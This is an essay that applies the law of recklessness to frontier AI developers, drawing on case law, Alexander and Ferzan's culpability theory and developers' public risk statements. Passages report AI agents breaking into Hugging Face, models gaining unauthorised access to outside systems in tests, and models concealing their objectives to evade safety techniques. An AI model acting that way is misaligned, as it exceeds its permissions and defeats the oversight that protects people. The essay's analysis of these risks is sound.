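# Recklessness and insufficient regard for others in frontier AI development

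## What is recklessness, and how does it differ from negligence and intention?

Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk of harm to others. Criminal lawyers use the concept to distinguish people who saw a danger and went ahead from people who never noticed it. The concept also appears in tort law and in moral philosophy, where writers disagree about why reckless people deserve blame. Some argue that they deserve it because they give too little weight to other people's interests.

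Some frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have said that such systems could cause harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. They continue to build them and promise very large benefits. Whether that is reckless depends partly on what the word means, and lawyers have given it more than one meaning.

### Four states of mind

Suppose a man drives toward a pedestrian crossing without slowing down and breaks a woman's leg. If he recognised her as a witness due to testify against him and steered at her, he injured her purposely. If he had never seen her before and was trying to catch a flight, but knew the crossing was so crowded that he was practically certain to hit someone, he injured her knowingly, even though he would have been delighted if everyone had jumped clear.

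A driver approaches a crossing half hidden by a parked van. He is reckless if he realises that somebody may be stepping out from behind the van but keeps his speed because he is late. If he was choosing a song on his phone and never noticed the crossing, though an attentive driver would have, he was negligent.

These four states come from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the drafters wrote the section mainly for legislatures. They wanted them to replace vague old terms such as "maliciously" with four defined ones, ranked from most to least culpable.

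Purpose is what most people mean by intention, and the Code treats the two words as equivalent. A driver who aims at his enemy from a long way off acts purposely even if he will probably miss, because purpose does not depend on the odds of success. Recklessness requires no such aim. Confusing the two can compromise a trial. Crimeline's *Atta-Dankwa* (2018) describes an English case in which a jury had to decide whether a woman had driven her car at another woman with intent to do serious harm. When the jurors asked for help with that charge, the judge gave them the test for recklessness, which belonged to a lesser charge. The court attributed the mistake to a "collective muddle".

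The line between recklessness and negligence matters just as much. If an American statute based on the Code does not specify the state of mind that an offence requires, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough for a conviction.

### The American definition in its parts

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that harm will result. His disregard of the risk must also be "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have acted in his situation, given what he was doing, why, and what he knew of the circumstances.

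So the driver has to be aware of the risk; it is not enough that he should have been. He doesn't have to want an injury or even think one is likely.

The risk must be substantial, but the drafters did not specify a probability, and lawyers dispute how far a very grave harm can compensate for a low probability. The risk must also be unjustifiable, which depends partly on the driver's reasons. Passing the van at high speed may be justifiable if a passenger is bleeding to death, but not if the driver is late for lunch. The requirement of a gross deviation excludes the small lapses that law-abiding drivers commit, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit on a clear road.

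The Code distinguishes recklessness from negligence by whether the person was aware of the risk, although people often think of recklessness as extreme carelessness. Its definition of negligence also requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross deviation, this time from the care that a reasonable person would take. The man with the phone may have created as much danger as the man who saw the van, but he did not notice it.

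### How English judges changed their minds

English judges adopted a similar test, abandoned it for two decades, and then returned to it. The test originated in a case where a man who was short of money tore a gas meter from a cellar wall and stole the eight shillings inside. He left the gas running, although there was a stop tap within two feet. The gas seeped through a loosely cemented wall into the next house and partially asphyxiated Sarah Wade, an elderly woman who was asleep there.

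In *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957), a man who had stolen a gas meter was charged with "maliciously" causing a woman to take a noxious thing, the escaping gas. The trial judge told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction because the theft, though wicked, did not show that he had foreseen anyone breathing the gas. The court held that malice required either an intention to do that kind of harm or recklessness about it, which meant foreseeing that the harm might happen and going ahead anyway. Malice did not require ill will toward the victim, so a person who sincerely wishes everybody well can still be reckless.

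People can escape a test of pure awareness by not thinking about the risk. Crosby (2008), in *Recklessness*, describes how judges in the 1970s stretched the test to cover defendants who had suppressed their knowledge of a risk. In *Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords, then the highest court, went much further. Lord Diplock proposed that a person is reckless if he creates an obvious risk of damaging property and either gives no thought to it or recognises some risk and carries on. On the same day, the Lords applied a version of this test to reckless driving, requiring the risk to be serious as well as obvious, so the man choosing a song could now count as reckless.

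Under the *Caldwell* test, some people who are hard to blame counted as reckless. In one later case that Crosby discusses, magistrates had acquitted a girl with learning difficulties, but the appeal judges sided with the prosecution because the risk had to be obvious only to an ordinary prudent person, not to her. The test also seemed to exclude people who had considered the matter and wrongly decided that there was no risk, since they had neither failed to think nor recognised a danger.

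Judges read that gap narrowly. In *Shimmen*, the defendant had been acquitted on the ground that he believed he had eliminated the risk. The appeal judges concluded from his evidence that he thought only that he had reduced it as far as he could, so he was still reckless under the test. That seems right on any awareness test too, because someone who knows he has only reduced a risk is still aware of what remains, even though his precautions may make it reasonable to take.

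The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in 2003 in *R v G*. Two boys, aged 11 and 12, had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, thrown them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread. But the judge, following *Caldwell*, told the jury to make no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them.

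According to the case summary in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the Lords allowed the appeal and held that a person is reckless about a result if he realises that his act might cause it and if going ahead is unreasonable "in the circumstances known to him". They reasoned that someone who genuinely does not perceive a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that, unless he failed to see the risk because he had chosen to get drunk.

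This test depends partly on what the driver actually knew and partly on whether it was reasonable to keep going, knowing that. The court decides what was reasonable, and the driver's own opinion does not settle it. The English wording does not separately require a substantial risk or a gross deviation, so a fairly small risk could be enough if there was no decent reason for taking it.

### The word in civil cases

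American courts also use the word in tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, and where its meaning is much less settled. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp, 2008) examines the definition in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the institute that drafted the penal code. Under that definition, a person can be reckless if he merely has "reason to know" facts that would alert a reasonable person to the danger. The danger must be substantially greater than the minimum for negligence. The man with the phone knows that he is looking at a screen while driving through a town, so he might well be reckless in a civil suit even if he never noticed the crossing.

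Some states require more. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* (2025), a jury instruction for elder abuse cases, requires that the defendant knew harm was "highly probable". The Massachusetts instruction *Recklessness* (2022) requires that the defendant intended the conduct, though not the harm, and that the conduct made serious injury or death highly likely. A one-in-twenty chance of harm would probably not meet either standard.

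In a civil case, the label "reckless" can expose a defendant to punitive damages, and it allows an injured footballer to sue an opponent whom he could not sue for negligence. Rapp suspects that judges often call conduct reckless because they feel it would be wrong to leave the injured person with nothing. If so, civil courts' use of the word is weak evidence of what recklessness is.

### Wrong acts, blame and points of view

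Culpability is how much a person deserves blame for an act, which is different from how wrong or harmful the act was. The boys in *R v G* did great harm but, in the Lords' view, had no culpable state of mind. Conversely, if the driver who saw the van races past it and the crossing happens to be empty, he is to blame even though he has harmed nobody.

A justification makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, and the bleeding passenger may provide one. An excuse leaves the act wrong but removes or reduces the blame. If a hijacker holds a gun to the driver's head and orders him to keep going, the people on the crossing can rightly complain about what the driver does to them, but few would blame him much. An AI company that points to future cures for disease is claiming a justification. One that pleads pressure from its rivals may have only an excuse, and by offering it the company would concede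 that the act was wrong.

Whether an act is permissible can also depend on the standpoint from which it is judged. Suppose that nobody is behind the van, but it is half past three and there is a school on the corner. Driving on was harmless from what philosophers call the fact-relative standpoint, that is, given how things really are. The driver should still have slowed down from the evidence-relative standpoint, given the evidence available to him. But if he believed, wrongly and without having checked, that the school was closed for the holidays, his act may be acceptable from the belief-relative standpoint, given what he believed. A charge of recklessness always involves the driver's beliefs, because he must be aware of a risk. It is much less clear which standpoint should decide whether the risk was justified.

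### Which act of an AI company could be reckless?

Imagine a company that believes its next system has a 5% chance of killing most people and a 50% chance of bringing large medical and economic gains. It does not aim at anyone's death, so it does not act purposely. Nor does it act knowingly, since 5% is nowhere near practical certainty. But it has noticed the danger, so it is not merely negligent about it either. If the company is at fault for the risk it has noticed, the fault is recklessness, and the argument has to be about whether the risk is large enough and whether anything justifies it. (The word "person" in the *Model Penal Code* can include a corporation, though what it takes for a corporation to be aware of something is a difficult question in itself.)

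Building the system involves more than one act, however. The first is starting a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce the model. At that point the company has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do. The dangers include theft of the model and harmful behaviour that nobody is yet looking for.

Then its staff test the model. A test can endanger outsiders, for instance if the testers let the model act on the open internet, but if they skipped testing, the developer would make every later decision without knowing how the model behaves.

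Next, or sometimes at the same time, the company uses the model internally. Employees give it real work, such as writing code, and access to the company's own computers. Finally, the company releases the model to customers, some of whom may mean harm. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot take them back.

The 5% is the risk from this whole course of action. Suppose one percentage point comes from training, testing and internal use, and the other four from release. A company that starts training and is truly prepared to stop takes a much smaller risk by starting than one that has already decided to release whatever comes out. The company also learns more along the way. If the tests go badly and it releases the model anyway, it disregards a danger it could only guess at when training began.

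When conduct is divided into steps like this, the plan that joins them needs to be judged as well as each step. A driver who only asks whether the next metre of road is safe will nearly always find that it is, and will drive straight over the crossing.

Failures to act can also be reckless. The Massachusetts instruction *Recklessness* expressly covers them, and Rapp mentions a corporation that knew its gas tank was leaking and had a legal duty to repair it. The court treated the corporation's inaction as an intentional omission. Skipping a safety test could be such a failure, at least where the company has a duty to run the test.

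Conduct can be judged morally reckless without a legal verdict. A criminal court decides whether prosecutors have proved a defined offence against a particular defendant, and the definition can change while the conduct stays the same. In *R v G*, the jury convicted the boys under one test of recklessness and the Lords cleared them under another. Legal and moral judgments can also differ in a single case. Crosby points out that a person who shows callous disregard for others may escape a test of awareness because he never considered the effect of what he was doing, and the philosopher Antony Duff has argued that such a failure to notice can itself amount to recklessness. A person can also be blamed before anyone is injured, as the driver who speeds past the van can be before he reaches the crossing.

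## What have AI developers said about the dangers and benefits of their work?

The invented company is assumed to believe that its next system has a 5% chance of killing most people. Evidence that real developers are aware of such dangers comes mostly from their leaders' statements in interviews, essays and, in Anthropic's case, a filing for investors. Several leaders have acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have often meant different events, and their best-known probability estimates are not about a single company's next system.

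### The 2023 statement and its signatories since

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. Elon Musk, who launched xAI that summer, had already signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

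The statement gives no probability, so people could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Recklessness also depends on what people believe when they act, and the statement is more than three years old, so it may not reflect what its signers believe now.

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). Lately he has been more guarded. In July 2026, he declined to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity and said it probably won't kill everyone (TMZ, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*). In September, he warned of "two ways AI progress could go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*) and said that safety, not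 business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*).

Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no figure for the risk, because a figure would suggest precision nobody has. He said the risk was definitely not zero and probably not negligible. That April, Google DeepMind researchers had published a long paper on preventing AI from causing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole.

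Of the two leaders who had not signed, Musk has been much blunter. In February 2025, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of annihilation. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He did not say how bad the danger might be.

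In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Altman and Musk both responded that they wanted to slow down too (Ronacher, 2026, *P(doom)*).

### What the percentages refer to

Amodei's estimate is probably the most quoted. On a podcast in October 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. He included misuse by people or states, conflict between them, and models going wrong by themselves. In September 2025, at an event held by the news site Axios, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

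Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction, though people often repeat them as if they were. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the 10 to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) calls it the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is closer to what Amodei said. A major war that AI helped start could fit his wording and still leave most people alive.

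CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a September 2026 estimate by Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic. His figure is lower than Amodei's 25%, but it is arguably more frightening because it refers to a worse outcome, human extinction.

These estimates are rough. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has given 10 to 20%, said that anyone offering such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", Scribner reports. Nobody should therefore treat a leader's number as a measurement, or make much of a change from 20% to 25%. But a leader can be aware of a danger without a precise estimate, just as the driver who sees the parked van is aware that somebody may step out without having a percentage in mind.

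A bigger difficulty is that the figures cover AI development as a whole. A leader can think that civilisation faces a 25% risk and that his own company adds almost nothing to it, or even reduces it. Amodei holds something like this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risks depend on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, and that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

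So the 10 to 25% figure cannot simply replace the 5% in the invented case. But Amodei's admission that the risk will never be zero also matters, because a developer who says that his precautions reduce the danger is aware of the remaining risk, as the defendant in *Shimmen* was.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, Amodei underestimates the danger, though he knows it exists.

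Amodei's most specific warning is about a lesser disaster. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), responded to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### What Anthropic told investors

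Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run it with appropriate safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

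That sentence drew the headlines, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. In it, the company reports that people have concerns but doesn't say whether it shares them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down "quite a lot".

Anthropic was more direct about smaller matters. ABC News reports that the company conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete", that people had got around them, and that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic also wrote that models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well they are aligned. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills,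 2026) adds that the company thinks capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic said it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own.

These admissions are better evidence of what the developers knew than the sentence about humanity, just as a driver's admission that his brakes are worn tells you more about what he knows than his agreeing that cars can kill.

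Risk factors are still hard to interpret as evidence. Companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so listing a danger does not show that anyone thinks it likely. They also want to sell shares, which gives them a reason to sound safe. The State of AI, a news site, pointed out before the filing that risk factors exist to warn investors that they might lose money, and that securities law has no settled language for a product that might help to end humanity.

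Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. On the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company acknowledges that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It would therefore be hard for Anthropic to argue that the safety of outsiders is not its concern.

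### The delay to training

On November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably the model does what its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

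*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes other voluntary precautions. Anthropic has paused some model launches and given outside evaluators access similar to employees'. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Delaying a model is a bigger sacrifice than writing an essay, so it is better evidence that Amodei takes the danger seriously. It is also evidence that Anthropic knows about the danger. The company has in effect said that its protections in November were not good enough for the next generation of models. If it starts training in January without having improved them, that statement would count heavily against it, because it couldn't claim to have been unaware of the danger.

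Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. A commenter below StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow its development alone, yet a month later the company announced that it had done so for at least six weeks. Either its plans changed or the filing was a poor guide to them.

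Amodei thinks Anthropic should continue developing AI. In his November essay, he called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In September he had written that "building it too fast is reckless". He and his critics therefore agree that a developer can be reckless, but disagree about what pace is too fast.

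### The benefits they promise

The most specific promises are medical. Amodei wrote in the September essay that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Hassabis told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that an end to disease might be within reach in about a decade. People will be able to check by the mid-2030s whether this has happened, although "could" and "might" make the claims hard to prove wrong. Neither man gave a probability, whereas the invented company gives its benefits a 50% chance.

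The other promises are vaguer. Amodei also expects AI to greatly accelerate economic growth, create abundance and bring about a renaissance of democracy, but he does not say how much growth or in which countries. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) mentions enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, global peace, and work and meaning. It is hard to say what would count as failing to deliver some of these. In the filing, as quoted by ABC News, Anthropic said more cautiously that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach", and only "if managed well".

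Anthropic also claims a different kind of benefit, that its existence makes everyone else's AI safer. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". The company publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its good practices attract recruits whom rivals also want. In the November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He argues that the overall risk is therefore lower than it would be without Anthropic.

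The recruiting story describes a real mechanism, but a small one compared with the danger, and Amodei doesn't estimate how much risk it removes. He concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that its own safety standards are badly inadequate.

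Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post put numbers on the argument. If things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then dropping out is a bad bet. This conclusion depends on the 20-point gap, and a company's leaders are not well placed to judge how much safer they are than their competitors. Whether any of these benefits justifies the risk is a separate question.

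### Developers who see little danger

Some AI developers don't believe the warnings. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, says that any estimate is a wild guess but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Scribner. In 2015, Andrew Ng, who helped found the AI laboratory Google Brain, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

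If a developer sincerely agrees with Ng and thinks his next system has no chance of killing most people, he cannot consciously disregard that risk, so under the *Model Penal Code* he is at most negligent about it. This is true even if he has read Hinton's estimate, because people can understand a warning and not believe it. A developer who says publicly that his work may kill everyone is therefore more exposed to a charge of recklessness than one who dismisses the idea, even if their systems are equally dangerous.

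LeCun's position differs slightly from Ng's, because a risk much less likely than nuclear war still has some probability. A developer who believes in a one-in-a-million risk is aware of that risk, so the argument is about whether it is big enough to matter. A developer can also dismiss extinction while knowing that his model helps hackers, and he may be reckless about the hacking. If he cancels a safety test because he suspects he would dislike the result, he is wilfully ignorant, which is a different failing from honest disbelief.

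Some developers may think that today's models are harmless but that later ones will be dangerous. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Scribner summarises it, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. A developer who accepted that judgment might be unaware of any such risk when releasing this year's model, but fully aware of it when starting to train a more powerful one.

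### Do they mean it?

Some critics suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch, because they imply that the technology is powerful enough to end the world. The British politician Darren Jones described a debate ranging from fears of "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

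AI developers may well profit from warning about the dangers of their work, but they can still believe what they say. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Hubinger gave his estimate weeks before his employer tried to sell shares, and just after a colleague had resigned with the warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The timing suggests that he wasn't trying to advertise the company.

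Reassuring statements need the same scrutiny. Altman's refusal to give a number is compatible with almost any belief, because an executive who worries about lawsuits has reason to avoid numbers. Amodei's optimism that careful work can make the risks very small is convenient for him. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to take that position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. But people often come to believe what their plans depend on, so Amodei may still be sincere.

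Better evidence would come from private records, such as the estimates that staff gave one another before a training run or the objections that managers overruled. Public statements can at least show that the speaker has thought about the danger. Someone who signed a statement about extinction cannot claim that the possibility never occurred to him, though he can still claim to have decided that his own company would not cause it.

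## Can all criminal culpability be reduced to taking unjustified risks?

A developer isn't to blame just for doing work he knows is dangerous, since surgeons and bus drivers also know that they might kill someone. To decide whether he is reckless, we have to weigh the danger he sees against his reasons for going ahead. The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan proposed a simple way of doing this in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They believe it accounts for everything that makes a criminal culpable, whether he is a murderer or a dangerous driver.

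The idea goes back to Alexander's *Insufficient Concern* (2000), published in the *California Law Review*. The same issue included Joshua Dressler's *Does one mens rea fit all?* (2000; mens rea is the guilty state of mind that a crime requires) and Douglas Husak's *Holistic retributivism* (2000). Husak later took part in a workshop on the manuscript of the sequel, *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* (2018). So did Kenneth Simons, who had criticised the first book at length in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010).

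### Risks and reasons

Alexander and Ferzan hold that a person's culpability depends on the risks she believes she is imposing on others and on her reasons for imposing them. Under their rule, which Simons quotes, she should act only if the interests she is trying to advance, discounted by the chance that she will fail to advance them, outweigh the risks as she estimates them.

This can be written as a formula. Take each harm that the act might do, give its seriousness the letter H, and multiply it by p, the probability that the person assigns to it. Then take each good she hopes to do, B, and multiply it by q, the probability that she will achieve it. She is culpable if

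p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + … > q₁B₁ + q₂B₂ + …

and the bigger the gap, the more culpable she is. Alexander and Ferzan would punish only a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would do, so someone whose reasons almost justify the risk would escape punishment.

Whether a risk is justified depends on the probabilities as the person estimates them, even if her estimates are foolish, and on the actual importance of the interests at stake, whatever she thinks of them. If she risks a stranger's leg for the sake of her lunch, her belief that the lunch matters more doesn't justify the risk.

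Suppose the driver who sees the parked van thinks the chance of killing somebody is one in a thousand. If he is late for lunch, the few minutes he saves are worth far less than a thousandth of a life. If he has a bleeding passenger and saving those minutes raises the passenger's chance of survival by twenty percentage points, the expected gain is two hundred times the expected loss.

On this account, purpose, knowledge and recklessness, which the *Model Penal Code* treats as separate states of mind, become one. The man rushing to the airport acted knowingly because he was practically certain he would hit someone at the crowded crossing, but that only means his p was close to one. The man who steered at the witness acted purposely, which means he had one of the worst possible reasons. Negligence, the Code's fourth state of mind, no longer counts as culpable because a negligent person hasn't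 assigned any probability to the harm. The account also drops the Code's separate requirement that the risk be substantial, which *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), a chapter of the first book, treats as part of the question of justification.

There is a case for abandoning the Code's ranking, in which purpose is always worse than recklessness. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* compares women who deliberately kill abusive partners, often after the police and shelters have failed them, with Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Chauvin did not intend Floyd's death, so the law treats his kind of killing as less serious. But he could easily have made the arrest without endangering Floyd, while the women may have seen no other way to escape the abuse.

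The article proposes asking whether a person would have taken a less harmful option if there had been one, even if it were somewhat worse for her. This question is also useful for AI developers. A developer who keeps looking for safer methods and pays for them shows more concern for other people than one who has never looked, even if both estimate the risk from their next system at 5%.

### The invented company's sum

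If "most people" means five billion, a 5% chance of killing them comes to 250 million expected deaths. The hypothetical company gives its benefits only a 50% chance, so they would have to be worth 500 million lives to balance the risk. If the system would prevent 25 million deaths a year that nothing else would have prevented, it would have to do so for twenty years. Before counting economic gains, the company would therefore pass the test if it expected the system to do this for forty years, but not if it expected only ten.

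So the formula doesn't automatically condemn the company, even though the danger is enormous, but it does require the company to have a definite idea of the benefits. "AI will cure disease" is too vague, because most of the value depends on how many deaths the system prevents and how much sooner it prevents them than anyone else would have.

The result also depends on the company's alternatives. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 5% to 1% and leave the chance of the benefits unchanged. We would lose 125 million expected lives because the cures would arrive ten years later, but the lower risk would save 200 million. Going ahead now is therefore unjustified compared with waiting, even for the company that expects forty good years.

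Alexander and Ferzan might not insist on this comparison. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it, either to a track where it will kill two or to one where it will kill one. They don't think the law should require him to choose the track with one person, because he might then do nothing and let the five die. By the same reasoning, the law might allow a developer to build quickly as long as that was better than not building at all.

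Simons objects that what people deserve doesn't depend on how they would respond to a rule. That seems right. If the man at the switch knows he can save another life just by choosing the other track, he has no good reason to kill the second person.

### Darla and her friend

For Alexander and Ferzan, people show "insufficient concern" through their choices, whatever they feel. In their example, Darla plays Russian roulette with Abe, whom she is very fond of. She pulls the trigger and kills him. She may be devastated, and in one sense she cared about him all along, but she showed insufficient concern by choosing to risk his life for a game.

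Simons, who disagrees with them about much else, also thinks that even enormous remorse doesn't cancel the indifference shown by a person's actions. An AI executive who worries deeply about extinction is therefore no less culpable than one who has the same beliefs and reasons but doesn't worry, and neither is culpable if those reasons are good enough.

### Luck and inattention

If Abe had survived, Darla would be exactly as culpable. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009), in *Only Culpability, Not Resulting Harm, Affects Desert*, argue that a person shows respect or disrespect for others by whether she knowingly risks harming them. Any resulting harm adds nothing to what she deserves, they argue, because she can choose what risks to take but not how things turn out.

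In one of their examples, a gang initiates twenty new members by having each fire a rifle at a victim. Only one rifle holds a live round, and nobody knows which. It would be odd to blame the member who happened to fire the live round more than the other nineteen.

Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, thinks that results should affect how much someone is punished. People live with luck everywhere else: an investor who loses money can't demand half the profits of an equally careful investor who made money. He argues that someone who chooses wrongly also takes the chance that the state will punish him more if he does harm. Punishing him shows the victim that she matters. The state also couldn't police every unjustified risk, so punishing people who cause harm is a practical way to deter others from taking such risks.

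This last argument doesn't work well for a catastrophe. If the hypothetical company's 5% risk leads to one, there may be no court to punish anybody and few people left to deter. Waiting for the result before assigning blame would then be useless, even if it has merit for careless driving. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, a company that takes an unjustified 5% risk is just as culpable if no harm results.

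Their treatment of unnoticed risks is harder to accept. Sam and Ruth, an ambitious couple, are giving a dinner party for people who could help their careers. They put their small child in the bath, start the water and go downstairs to greet guests, meaning to be back in plenty of time. They become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget the child, with tragic consequences.

Alexander and Ferzan don't think the couple deserve punishment. When the couple went downstairs, they believed they were taking very little risk. Once they had forgotten the child, they had no way to make themselves remember, and nobody can be obliged to do what they can't.

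Simons thinks that the couple could have remembered, because they knew that they had left a child in a filling bath and were capable of attending to it. He then changes the story so that they do remember, but tell each other that the child must be safe because they would hear a splash or a scream. They draw this terrible inference because they want to stay at the party. Yet they sincerely believe that there is no danger, so it is difficult for Alexander and Ferzan to blame them.

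AI developers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a company assumes, without ever checking, that its monitoring software would catch any model that misbehaved. If its managers really believe this, their estimate of the risk, p, is close to zero and they are not culpable, even though their belief is an untested assumption.

When someone acts without being aware of a risk, Alexander and Ferzan can sometimes find them culpable for an earlier choice. They imagine a driver who notices one evening that his brakes are soft, knows he will probably forget by morning, and decides not to write himself a note. He may be culpable that evening even if he has forgotten about the brakes when he drives off the next day. Similarly, a manager who decides not to record a safety problem may be culpable for that decision, because she knows her colleagues will later act without the information. But this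 reasoning doesn't apply to people who never noticed the problem in the first place.

### When does a developer lose control?

*The Locus of Culpability* (Alexander, Ferzan and Morse 2009) argues that a person can plan something terrible for months without being culpable, and becomes culpable only when he releases an unjustifiable risk that he no longer completely controls. On this view, a man who lights the long fuse of a bomb, certain that he can put it out, becomes culpable only when he lets it burn too close to the bomb for him to stop it.

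The requirement is less lenient than it sounds, because the control has to be complete. If the man thinks he might trip on his way to the fuse, he has already released a small risk. Simons makes the same point about someone who carries a loaded gun and realises he might drop it.

Alexander (2011), in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, gives several reasons for waiting until a person no longer has control before treating them as culpable. People change their minds, and they can't be sure what circumstances they will face. All intentions about the future are also conditional. *Redoing Criminal Law* (2021), a review of the sequel, illustrates this with a robber who says "your money or your life". He intends to kill if his victim refuses to pay, but convicting him of attempted murder would be strange. Alexander accepts that the state may punish people who are still preparing a crime, but only to prevent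 harm, not because they deserve it.

Walen finds this "deeply mistaken". He imagines a gunman who chases a man through a crowd, trying to get a clear shot, and loses him. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, the gunman is culpable only for frightening people, because he never fired and might have decided not to. He is just as culpable as a practical joker who runs through the crowd waving a toy gun. Alexander and Ferzan could add that the gunman probably knew his gun might go off by accident. But risking an accident is surely not the main thing he did wrong.

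Surprisingly, the requirement implies that an AI company that starts training with a firm plan to release the model however it turns out has done nothing culpable yet, as long as the company is certain it can keep the model secure and delete it.

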